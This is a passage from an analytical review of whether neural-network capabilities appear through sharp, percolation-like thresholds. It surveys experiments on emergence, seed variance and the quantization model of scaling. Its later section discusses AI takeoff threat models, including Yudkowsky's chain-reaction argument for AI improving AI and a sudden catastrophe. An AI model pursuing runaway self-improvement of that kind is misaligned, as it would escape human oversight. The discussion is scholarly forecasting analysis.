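Other researchers have looked for percolation inside the network itself. The nodes of their graphs are neurons or groups of parameters, not skills.

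*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports that a giant component forms in a graph of neurons early in training. At the transition, the largest cluster grows in proportion to the number of neurons in the graph, and the average number of links per neuron stays roughly constant, as at the threshold of a random graph. The transition comes earlier with a higher learning rate and does not depend on the number of examples per step. Of these results, this one is the closest to a random-graph transition in a trained network. But the connections later fade, so being in one large cluster is not a monotone property of training time. A connected graph of neurons also doesn't imply that the network can combine skills.

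Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, study a different graph, in which two parts of the network are linked when their parameters have come close together and stayed close. Neurons in the same layer are interchangeable, and training can bring two of them to almost the same parameters, after which they act as one. As training continues, the linked parts merge into larger groups.

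Clusters can merge far more abruptly in a network built from nested groups of identical units than in the random graph G(n,p). The giant component of a random graph grows by absorbing much smaller clusters, so it never jumps by a noticeable share of the nodes. In the nested network, two large groups can merge at once. If each holds a quarter of the units, the largest cluster jumps from 25% to 50% of the network.

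Clusters merge at different times in different runs, so Ramachandran and Sra looked for peaks in the variation between runs. If two clusters of equal size merge, the variance of the largest cluster's size, divided by the square of its mean, should peak at 1/8 when the merger has happened in a third of the runs. They observed series of peaks in small networks trained on images and tabular data, and in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic. They measured when the peaks occurred but not how high they were.

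This is evidence for a different kind of percolation from the one in the skill-graph theories. The links are not independent, because the network's symmetry makes whole blocks merge. A large cluster also means that the network has become simpler, not that it has more skills to combine.

Links are independent in dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random. *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* (2025) applies percolation theory to the links that remain. This randomness comes from the training method and is not evidence about which skills a network acquires.

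### Steep curves without a graph

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that papers on language models often use "emergence" for any surprising jump in benchmark accuracy. Some of these papers also call the jump a phase transition.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, used five seeds to train a 3.6-million-parameter transformer to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They generated text at intervals during training and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of correct words rose from 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, but the loss showed no sign of a transition.

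For their main statistic, Hong and Hong divide the text into windows of 21 words, count the correct words in each, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. For rare, independent events this ratio is close to 1. As training progressed, it fell below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect ones. Hong and Hong interpret this as a change from random to organised use of words.

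But a window can't contain more than 21 correct words, and this limit alone produces much of the pattern. If each word is independently correct with probability r, the ratio is exactly 1 − r for correct words and r for incorrect ones. As r rises from 5% to 80%, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.95 to 0.20 and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.05 to 0.80, without any change in how the words are organised. The limit doesn't explain the cusps that Hong and Hong saw during the transition. But their study uses no graph model. It also covers only one size of network and leaves finite-size scaling, which measures how the transition sharpens as the system grows, to future work. They found a fairly steep change, but no evidence that a random-graph mechanism produced it.

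*Phase-Transitional Scaling* fits a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to each of 12 language-model capabilities. The curve has two parameters, the threshold's position and its sharpness. Of 48 comparisons, 47 supported the sigmoid, and it predicted new results four times as accurately as power laws did. Data complexity explained 89% of the variation in the threshold's position, and training dynamics explained 76% of the variation in its sharpness. After rescaling, a single curve accounted for 94% of the variance across architectures.

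These results would be useful for forecasting, but a good sigmoid fit is weak evidence about the cause. Almost any score that starts at a floor, rises and levels off at a ceiling looks like a sigmoid. The probability that a random graph contains a triangle also follows an S-shaped curve, although its threshold is coarse. Shifting and stretching each curve to match its own threshold and sharpness also removes most of the differences between S-shaped curves. A steep rise can also come from two opposing trends. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that scores on easy and hard questions can move in opposite directions as models grow, which keeps the average flat until both begin to rise.

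*Phase-Transitional Scaling* offers percolation as only one of three explanations. The second is a mean-field theory, in which each component responds to the average of the others. The third is that random noise in training eventually pushes the network over a barrier.

The three explanations lead to different predictions. If training has to wait for a random fluctuation to carry it over a barrier, the timing of the transition should vary widely between seeds. In a random graph, the transition should get sharper as the number of nodes increases, at a rate that depends on the property. A link between sharpness and training dynamics favours percolation only if those dynamics also change the size of the graph.

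### Abrupt learning in models that can be solved exactly

For some simplified networks, researchers can derive an abrupt transition mathematically instead of fitting a curve. In 2024 Hugo Cui and colleagues solved a model of a single attention layer, which can combine words based on their positions or their meanings. They let the number of training examples and the dimension of the data go to infinity at a fixed ratio. The lowest-loss solution relies on position below a critical ratio of examples to dimension, and on meaning above it.

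*From Approximation to Emergence* presents a similar result alongside the percolation model. The result concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, in a simplified form of attention called linear attention. Yue Lu and colleagues solved this model in a limit where several quantities grow together, including the dimension of the data and the number of training tasks. The network memorises the training tasks if there are too few different ones, but learns a method that works for new tasks if there are enough.

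The transition in these models occurs at nearly the same place in every large sample, as in the sharp threshold theorems. But the models have no graph of skills. In Cui and colleagues' model, the transition happens because one way of solving the task overtakes another, and no cluster has to form.

Learning can also be abrupt simply because it reinforces itself. Suppose m measures how closely a neuron matches the pattern it should learn, and m grows at a rate of m². Starting from 0.01, it takes 90 units of time to reach 0.1 but only eight more to reach 0.5. *Emergence and Scaling Laws in SGD Learning of Shallow Neural Networks*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn each component of a task in a sharp transition, according to Papernotes. Because the components take different amounts of time to learn, the total loss still falls as a smooth power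 law.

At least two well-understood causes of abrupt learning, competition between solutions and self-reinforcing growth, involve no random graph. We can't tell which cause is at work in a larger model just by finding a steep curve.

### Natural text and larger models

No published experiment appears to have tested the percolation model on a large language model or any other network trained on natural text. Lubana and colleagues suggest using Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training, but leave this to future work. Such a test would be much harder than theirs because it would require reconstructing the graph of entities and properties from the training text. Repeating their main test would also require changing the size of that graph and retraining the models.

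Abrupt changes do occur in training on natural text. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2022 study of 34 transformers by Catherine Olsson and colleagues. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The improvement coincided with the formation of induction heads, each of which relies on another attention head in an earlier layer. That explains why single-layer models did not show this change, and it suggests that the change depended on a few decisive parts rather than on many small pieces joining up.

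The nearest attempt on a larger model studied prompts rather than training. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid. They built a list by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one, then gave it to the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, which had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word.

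Accuracy improved slowly at first and then faster as the list got longer. Remembering which words had already appeared would have produced a different curve. The model's representations of the words came to match the grid shortly before accuracy began to climb. The list length at which the slope changed grew with the size of the grid, following a power law.

Park and colleagues propose percolation as a possible explanation, with each step of the walk revealing an edge until a large cluster forms. They call the analogy "still loose" and say that a proper test would need graphs at least a hundred times larger than the smallest. The grid also poses a difficulty, because separate clusters merge in percolation, but the edges covered by a single walk always form one connected cluster. The analogy could still work if the model learns an edge only after several exposures, since the learned edges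 might then form separate clusters.

Others dispute that the model works out the shape of the graph. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes a blog post in which Arditi identified induction heads in the same model and argued that they fully explain the transition. In this account, accuracy rises only because the prompt contains more examples for the heads to copy. A second post, by Ransome, replicated the findings and extended them to graphs of other shapes.

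## Does the chance of acquiring a capability jump with scale?

Most curves that people call phase transitions in neural networks come from one training run or the average of a few, but a sharp threshold concerns the share of runs that have a capability at each scale. Measuring that share takes many runs with different seeds at each of several sizes, which is practical only for small networks. The first debate about sudden abilities therefore relied on a single trained model at each size.

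### The dispute over scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance on such a task stays near chance up to a "critical threshold" of scale, then rises well above it. They also called this change a phase transition. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until training reached about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and Google's LaMDA models improved in the same way at about 10²³. On a test of word meanings in context, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size, but Google's PaLM did better than chance after 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

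Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from how answers are scored. If a model gets each digit right half the time, it gets a five-digit answer entirely right 3% of the time. At 70% per digit the figure is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. A steady improvement on single digits can therefore look like a sudden improvement on whole answers.

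Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored the answers of four GPT-3 models to arithmetic problems by how many tokens were wrong, and the jump became a steady improvement. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models beat chance on the original all-or-nothing score. More than 92% of the abilities listed as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump in networks that reconstruct images, where nobody had reported one, by choosing a strict enough score.

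The change is less abrupt than it looks. If the loss per token is ℓ, the chance of getting L tokens right in a row is about e^(−Lℓ). For this chance to rise from 5% to 95%, ℓ has to fall by a factor of 58, whatever the length of the answer. Longer answers delay the rise but don't make it steeper on a logarithmic scale. It looks like a jump partly because so few models lie along the curve. The largest of the four GPT-3 models has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

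Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the criticism. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was already improving among small models whose scores were still flat. But they considered this an incomplete explanation, because several of their examples were classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right.

Later work found some jumps that remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored snapshots saved during training on two sets of exam questions, using the probability the model assigned to the right answer. This continuous measure also began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps, which divides the total gain by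 the typical gain from one size to the next. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5, below the cut-off for a jump.

One reply to the scoring argument, in slides for a reading group at Stanford (2026), is that phase transitions are common in mathematics, such as in the existence of cliques in random graphs. But the appearance of a clique of any fixed size has a coarse threshold, so that example doesn't establish sharpness.

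A different score can show that a model was improving before it passed a test, but not how many other runs of the same size would have passed. If one 13-billion-parameter model can add and one 7-billion-parameter model can't, the chance of learning to add may have risen from 0% to 100% between the two sizes, or only from 40% to 60%.

### Two hundred runs at each size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues directly measured the chance that a network acquires a capability. Their wider networks were at first less likely to learn to count. An earlier version of the paper, *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), describes the same experiments.

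In their main task, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote the answer from the last digit to the first, and labels in the text marked which digits belonged together. One set of networks had six layers and 1 to 12 attention heads per layer (units that control which earlier tokens feed into each prediction). The other set had eight heads per layer and 1 to 12 layers. At each size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seeds.

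At the smallest size, no network could add 40-digit numbers. At larger sizes, the networks split into a group with very high accuracy and a group with very low accuracy. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the answers right. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew, except for a step between two and three layers. The average accuracy of the successful runs also rose gradually. But the most common score jumped from very low to very high at one size, because successes had begun to outnumber failures.

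The two groups appeared abruptly, at two heads or three layers. (An appendix lists two-layer networks among the most clearly divided, so the split may begin one layer earlier.) As soon as any runs succeeded, some had very high accuracy. Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which the split begins as the minimum capacity that the task requires. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that.

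*Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, a workshop paper by Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024), distinguished the effect of depth on the chance of success from the effect of width on how well successful runs perform. The later results on counting don't fit this distinction, because the chance of success also changed with width.

### Estimating the window

Zhao and colleagues plot the success rates without giving them as numbers, but their descriptions set limits on the window from 5% to 95%.

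| Task | What grows | Smallest size | Intermediate sizes | Largest sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Heads per layer, from 1 to 12 | No successes | Two groups from 2 heads, most distinct at 4 and 8 | A group of failures remains |
| Addition | Layers, from 1 to 12 | No successes | Two groups from 3 layers | A group of failures remains |
| Counting | Layers, starting from 1 | No successes | About 75% succeed with 2 layers | The group of failures disappears |

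Suppose that the chance of learning addition has reached 5% by two heads and is still below 95% at twelve. The window from 5% to 95% then spans at least a sixfold increase in width. The number of parameters in a transformer's layers grows with the square of their width, so it increases at least 36-fold. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so computation grows by roughly the same factor. The corresponding window in depth runs from three layers to more than twelve, at least a fourfold increase.

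A more cautious estimate uses only the two widths at which the groups were most distinct, 4 heads and 8 heads. If each group made up more than 5% of the runs at both widths, the window covers at least a fourfold increase in parameters.

If p grows as the square root of computation, these estimates mean that p at least doubles within the window and may increase sixfold or more. For comparison, p has to increase almost fourfold for a random graph to go from probably having no triangle to probably having one. So at this size, the transition in width is far too gradual to resemble a majority vote over thousands of skills.

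For counting, by contrast, the chance of success appears to jump between one layer and two. None of the 250 single-layer networks at each width succeeded, so the chance with one layer was almost certainly below 2%. With two layers it was about 75%. The number of layers must be whole, so there are no intermediate depths to test.

But this jump may have little to do with combining many skills. Counting to 60 may need one layer to build on another, as induction heads do. If so, a one-layer network can't learn it, whatever the seed, and no threshold theorem is needed to explain why adding a second layer makes a large difference.

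A wide window for addition also doesn't prove that its threshold is coarse, because the experiment kept the number of digits fixed. A proper test, which nobody appears to have done, would repeat the experiment with additions of, say, 20, 40 and 80 digits and check whether the window narrows relative to the critical size.

### How gradual odds produce sudden curves

When runs fall into two groups, successes and failures, training one network at each size will tend to show a jump even if the chance of success rises steadily. Suppose that networks of six increasing sizes have a 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% chance of success, and that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%. Averaged over many runs, the score rises by 17 points from each size to the next. With only one run at each size, the score rises by 85 points in at least one step.

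In a series with one run per size, however, every score is either 5% or 90%. About 61% of such series contain a single jump, which can come at any of the five steps between sizes, and every larger network after it succeeds. In the remaining 39%, a larger network fails although a smaller one succeeded, which looks like inverse scaling.

Zhao and colleagues found both sudden and gradual curves among their counting networks. Networks trained with seed 93 improved abruptly with scale, while those trained with seed 205 improved along nearly a straight line, even though the data and settings were the same. The same seed produces unrelated starting parameters in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws, and some series happen to look smoother than others.

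Runs of the peeling process also fall into two groups near its critical point, but the range of conditions with mixed outcomes shrinks as the number of skills increases. The addition experiment shows mixed outcomes over a wide range, which suggests that success doesn't depend on many independent pieces, or at least not in a way that averages out their randomness.

### Two groups under continuous measures

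In both tasks, the networks got credit only for answers with every digit right, so the scoring might have created the two groups. To check this, Zhao and colleagues took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged these losses across answers. They used the highest loss because one wrong digit among many would barely change an average over all the tokens. For addition, the networks still fell into two groups under this measure. For counting, the failures were more spread out, though still visible.

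They also looked for groups among language models, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In each run, they reset the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news articles and multiple-choice questions from the training set of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They did 80 runs of the smaller model and 20 of the larger one for each mixture.

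When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the data, the smaller models' losses on the exam formed several groups. At 5%, the weaker models all had similar accuracy, but their losses still fell into groups. So there were differences in the loss, a continuous measure, that didn't show up in accuracy, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the scoring argument. Across 80 runs, the losses on the training text formed a single smooth peak, so the runs that did better on the exam weren't simply better at everything.

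This experiment gives good evidence that language models can split into groups, but little evidence about how the chance of success changes with scale. Zhao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and the larger models made more passes through the data. All the runs also started from the same pretrained models, apart from the layers that were reset. Zhao and colleagues think the groups differ in whether the models learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a narrow skill compared with the knowledge the exam requires.

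Reinforcement learning runs can also split into groups. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), some networks learned to solve several classes of equations, while others solved mostly the easiest class and got stuck in short loops of actions on the rest. With a training method meant to reduce such failures, six of eight runs succeeded, scoring between 0.69 and 0.91 on the test. Checks found no sign that the failed runs had inactive neurons, unbalanced training data or collapsed internal representations.

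### Attention patterns as bottlenecks

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when it acquires an ability. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the prompt contains a string and then repeats all of it except the last token, which the model must supply. They counted a model as having the ability if, at the end of training, it gave the correct token the highest probability.

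Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds did. But ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true chance of success as low as 74%, so we can't tell from this experiment where the chance passes 95%.

The models that succeeded did so at very different points in training, though larger models were faster on average. In an individual run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive snapshots, which were 1,000 steps apart (less than 1% of training). Since this probability can take any value between 0 and 1, an all-or-nothing score can't explain the jump.

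The main results for each task come from a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that one model can master different prompts of the same kind at different times, so its average score over many prompts would rise less abruptly. They got similar results with three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something, as in "John gave a drink to" after a sentence that mentions both Mary and John. Most seeds around the size of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, lacked this last ability.

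To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first snapshot that could do a task with the one just before it. They ran the earlier snapshot, replacing only the patterns in some of its attention heads with those from the later one, a method called patching. Patching the 16 heads with the largest individual effects restored most of the missing probability. For the string task, these included one head that focused on the previous token and another that found the token to copy. Patching fewer heads had a smaller effect, so the ability depended on several heads together.

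This is strong evidence that the attention patterns were the last missing part in these models. They may not have been the only difficult part, because the earlier snapshot may already have learned everything else. The method also selects heads for their effect on the same prompt that it uses to measure the improvement, which tends to exaggerate the result. In the 410-million-parameter models, two prompts for the string task shared only about 6 of their 16 top heads, though that is nearly five times the overlap expected by chance.

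Baherwani and colleagues also built artificial tasks in which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one task, each of 16 output bits depended on three of 16 input bits, and the loss fell in steps. They traced one of these steps to two attention heads that together learned the pattern for a single output bit. Networks trained from different seeds learned the bits at different times and in different orders. When they biased the attention towards the right pattern from the start, the network learned the task almost immediately.

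In a second task, the network had to predict each cell in a row from three neighbouring cells in the row before. With 512 cells per row, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. With its attention biased in the same way as before, it started to improve after about 100 steps. The rule was the same in both cases, so the difficult part was finding the right cells.

### Waiting for the right pattern

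More attention heads made learning faster in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently, so having more heads makes it more likely that one finds it. In a simple model of such a search, an ability can appear in a single step of one run while the probability of acquiring it grows slowly with scale.

Suppose that each head has the same small chance of finding the pattern at every training step. Let x be the expected number of finds by the end of training, which is proportional to the number of heads times the number of steps. The probability of at least one find is:

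1 − e^(−x)

To cross the window, x has to grow 58-fold, as does the number of seven-node groups in a random graph. This is true even though each successful run acquires the ability at one particular step. The factor doesn't depend on the size of the network, so the threshold is coarse.

If the ability requires two patterns, and the heads find each one independently, the factor falls to about 15. With sixteen patterns, it falls to 3.2. The window narrows as the ability requires more patterns, but slowly, as it does for connectivity. The real process is surely more complicated, since finding one pattern may make the others easier to find.

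In this picture, a capability appears at the scale where the wait becomes shorter than the training run. How sharply the chance of acquiring it rises with scale depends on how quickly the wait falls and how much it varies between seeds. If the wait is inversely proportional to the number of heads, and nearly all waits lie within a factor of three of one another, tripling the number of heads is enough to raise the chance from near zero to near one.

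Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues, in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found that the time a small transformer takes to learn sparse attention patterns follows power laws that depend on the task, the architecture and the optimiser. A power law has no critical point, so the learning time changes smoothly. Repetition in the training data also made the patterns appear much sooner, so scale is only one factor in when an ability appears.

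*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) measured the variation between seeds by training six sizes of network with three seeds each. On hard tasks, the step at which networks first reached 50% accuracy and stayed there typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds. But every network learned the easy tasks early and the hard ones late. In all 54 combinations of hard task, size and seed, the geometry of the network's internal representations changed before the network learned the task.

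These studies test elementary abilities, and the largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues examined has fewer than half a billion parameters. Writing a working program probably depends on far more patterns than copying a string does. The window for programming could therefore be narrower if the patterns are independent, but it could stay wide if one pattern is much harder to learn than the rest.

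### A threshold in the data

In the random-graph theories, the randomness comes mainly from the text, which determines the links in the graph. The seeds in these experiments change the starting parameters and the order or selection of examples. All the Pythia models learned from the same text, so their runs are not independent samples of the skill graph. The experiments with several network sizes also did not vary the number of texts per skill, which has a critical value in the peeling process. The chance of success could therefore rise gradually as networks get wider and still jump as the amount of text increases.

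The Pythia results are some evidence against a sharp threshold of this second kind, at least for simple abilities. Each training step adds more text, so if there were a sharp threshold in the amount of text, all ten seeds at a given model size should learn a task at nearly the same step, but they did not do so for the string task. However, this task is a poor test of the random-graph theories, because copying a string depends on a few attention patterns rather than on connecting many facts or skills.

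The grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues varied the data used to train small transformers to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a network should produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A network that moves the first auxiliary verb instead gets this example wrong. All the training questions fitted both rules, but some of the other training sentences had a nested structure that favoured the correct one.

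When nested sentences made up 10% of these other sentences, the average accuracy over 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80%. Most networks had learned the correct rule, while others scored 0%. Even when all of the other sentences were nested, some networks learned the wrong rule. So the chance of success rose steeply at first but never reached 100%, as would happen if a fixed share of runs failed for reasons unrelated to p. The mixtures tested were too far apart to show exactly how steep the rise was.

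Here, larger networks also applied one rule more consistently, but which rule they applied varied between seeds. With 90% nested sentences, most three-layer networks scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%.

To test the random-graph explanation directly, researchers could draw a new graph for every run. In the artificial language of Lubana and colleagues, for example, they could train each network on its own random selection of entity–property pairs, then count how many networks had begun to infer new pairs after a given amount of data. They could repeat the experiment with larger languages to see whether the share of networks that infer new pairs rises from near zero to near one over a narrower range of data.

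## Can thresholds in skills make AI progress as a whole sudden?

Even if such an experiment found a sharp threshold, it would be a threshold in a single ability. People who expect sudden AI progress usually mean that AI as a whole will go from having modest effects to transforming the world in a short time. Inferring that broader claim from a threshold in one ability requires several more premises.

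### From one threshold to sudden progress

No single text states the whole argument. Assembled from several, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some abilities depend on many parts, and models gain these abilities over a narrow range of scale or some other quantity.
2. General ability, meaning competence at most of the tasks that people do, is one of these abilities, or else many separate abilities share a threshold.
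3. Developers will cross the range quickly in calendar time.
4. Models just below the threshold will affect the world far less than models just above it.
5. Therefore, the effect of AI on the world will jump.

In Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), Jacob Steinhardt argues for the first premise. He uses "emergence" to mean a qualitative change in behaviour caused by a quantitative change, as when ice melts. His examples from machine learning include arithmetic and in-context learning. He writes that emergent behaviour often, but not always, appears quickly at some threshold.

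Arguments for the second premise usually draw on human evolution. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains and are only three or four times larger, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. Our ancestors may have crossed a threshold because they gained one missing piece, or because many factors became good enough to work together. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a version of the argument in which a machine becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

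If a single last piece is decisive, something other than threshold theorems has to explain why it arrives suddenly. *Foom & Doom 1*, for example, predicts a sharp takeoff from a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has yet discovered. If many factors all have to be good enough, the capability is more like connectivity, whose threshold window narrows slowly as the system grows. We can't tell from human evolution how sharp the threshold was in either case, because it happened only once.

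AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) raises two further doubts about this evidence. Evolution was not selecting for the things humans now do well, so a process that did select for them might have produced useful intermediate stages. Humans may also owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence.

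The third premise is easier to accept, and it doesn't require a sharp threshold. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, more than 100 times as many. The window estimated for addition spans at least a 36-fold increase in parameters, and even a window that wide could fit between the two models.

### Would a slightly weaker model matter almost as much?

The fourth premise has caused the most debate. In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He concluded that someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse AI will already transform the world. He made this testable by predicting that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within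 a single year.

Yudkowsky replies to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an online exchange. He agrees that weaker precursors will exist but denies that their effects must be nearly as large. For example, the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled 10% as many transactions. Yudkowsky also expects laws and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI from having much effect on economic output, so output would stay on trend until a sudden catastrophe.

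AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, measures a jump in progress by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. By this measure, computer chess made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. AI Impacts verified only about five jumps of more than ten years and concluded that such jumps are rare in measures people care about. The count excludes cases where something entirely new first appears and a measure goes from zero to a positive number.

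Smooth technical progress can produce a jump in value, as when gradually improving boats become good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts replies by imagining that a gun that shoots at just over 500 metres per second is worth a hundred times as much as one just under that speed. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build the faster gun, so value for money wouldn't jump, though speed may. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since their explosive power per unit of mass jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not obviously do so.

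This reply works only if manufacturers know where the valuable threshold is, because they can't deliberately spend up to the value of a threshold that nobody has located. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that we have no idea where the thresholds for AI are. That ignorance makes a surprise more likely, but it doesn't show that a threshold exists.

### Chain reactions and random graphs

These arguments draw on melting ice, the evolution of brains and, most often, nuclear reactors, rather than on random graphs. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron releases. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come well before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answers that a reactor behaves very differently at a factor of 0.999 than at 1.001.

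AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains that this analogy is about one pile of nuclear material going from nearly inert to highly reactive, not about progress in weapons. Weapons also improved abruptly. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective.

A chain reaction does resemble the growth of a cluster in a random graph. If we start at one node of G(n,p) and move to its neighbours, then to theirs, each node leads to an average of c = np new ones. So c corresponds to the multiplication factor, and a giant component appears when c passes 1. But at c = 1.001 the giant component contains only about 0.2% of the nodes. A reactor behaves so differently at 0.999 and 1.001 because the multiplication repeats. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 divides the number of neutrons by about 22,000, while a factor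 of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000.

The peeling process has some of this feedback, since each skill learned can help the model learn others, but the cascade ends when the model has nothing left to learn from the training texts. Yudkowsky describes a different loop, in which AI improves AI. That loop could have a threshold whether or not skills form a random graph. AI Impacts answers that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate events, so we would need a specific reason to expect this one to do so.

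In 1987, Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg came closer to a random-graph argument about AI as a whole when they predicted that large AI systems would go through phase transitions as their parts became more connected. In *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks* (1987), Shrager, Hogg and Huberman confirmed the prediction for one type of system, in which activity spreads from node to node to find the nodes most closely related to its source. The system's behaviour changed abruptly when they varied the pattern of connections or the settings that control how activity spreads. *Intelligence is not Artificial* later applied the idea to superhuman machines, with a hypothetical sequence of phase transitions instead of a single one.

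The recent skill-graph theories mostly deal with particular abilities. Liao and colleagues come closest to the second premise with their result that subjects share a threshold when texts thoroughly mix skills from those subjects. That result concerns skills learned from one body of text, not the effect of AI on the world.

### How many jumps make a smooth curve

Even if every skill a model learns has a sharp threshold, overall progress could still be smooth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain how in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a network learns indivisible pieces, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. Models learn quanta in order of how often they are useful, and larger models learn more of them.

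The last assumption is that frequencies follow a power law. The kth quantum helps with a share of predictions equal to:

p(k) = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each prediction depends on just one quantum. Learning that quantum reduces the loss on those predictions from b to a. A model with the first n quanta then has the loss:

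L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

Replacing the sum with an integral gives:

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) × n^(−α) / (α × ζ(α+1))

The excess loss, L(n) − a, is therefore a power law in n, the number of quanta. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the total number of parameters N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α).

To work out how loss depends on the amount of data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs at least τ relevant examples to learn a quantum. In a training set of D examples, about D × p(k) use the kth quantum, so the last quantum learned is the nth, where D × p(n) = τ. Then n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

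"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports an α of 0.083 for the Pythia language models. At that value, the first quantum removes 8% of the avoidable loss and the thousandth removes 0.0045%. A network with a thousand quanta still has 54% of the avoidable loss left, and one with a million has 30%. A network learns each quantum all at once, but after the first few, none visibly changes the total loss. The quantization model predicts that jumps in the loss get smaller as training runs grow.

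No random graph is involved. The order of learning is fixed, and the curve is smooth because the quanta arrive at different scales.

### Testing the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on 500 parity tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each input specified a task and contained 100 bits, three of which determined the answer. As training data and network width increased, small networks learned the tasks roughly from most to least frequent. Networks failed to learn each task below a rough scale and succeeded above it, but the average loss fell as a power law. The results were noisier for width than for data, perhaps because the random starting parameters affected which tasks a network learned.

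The results for language models were less clear-cut. Seven Pythia models, with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters outside their embedding layers, predicted about 10 million tokens of text. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on many quanta, but acknowledge that learning might simply be gradual. Some of the sudden drops could also be noise, since there was only one run at each size.

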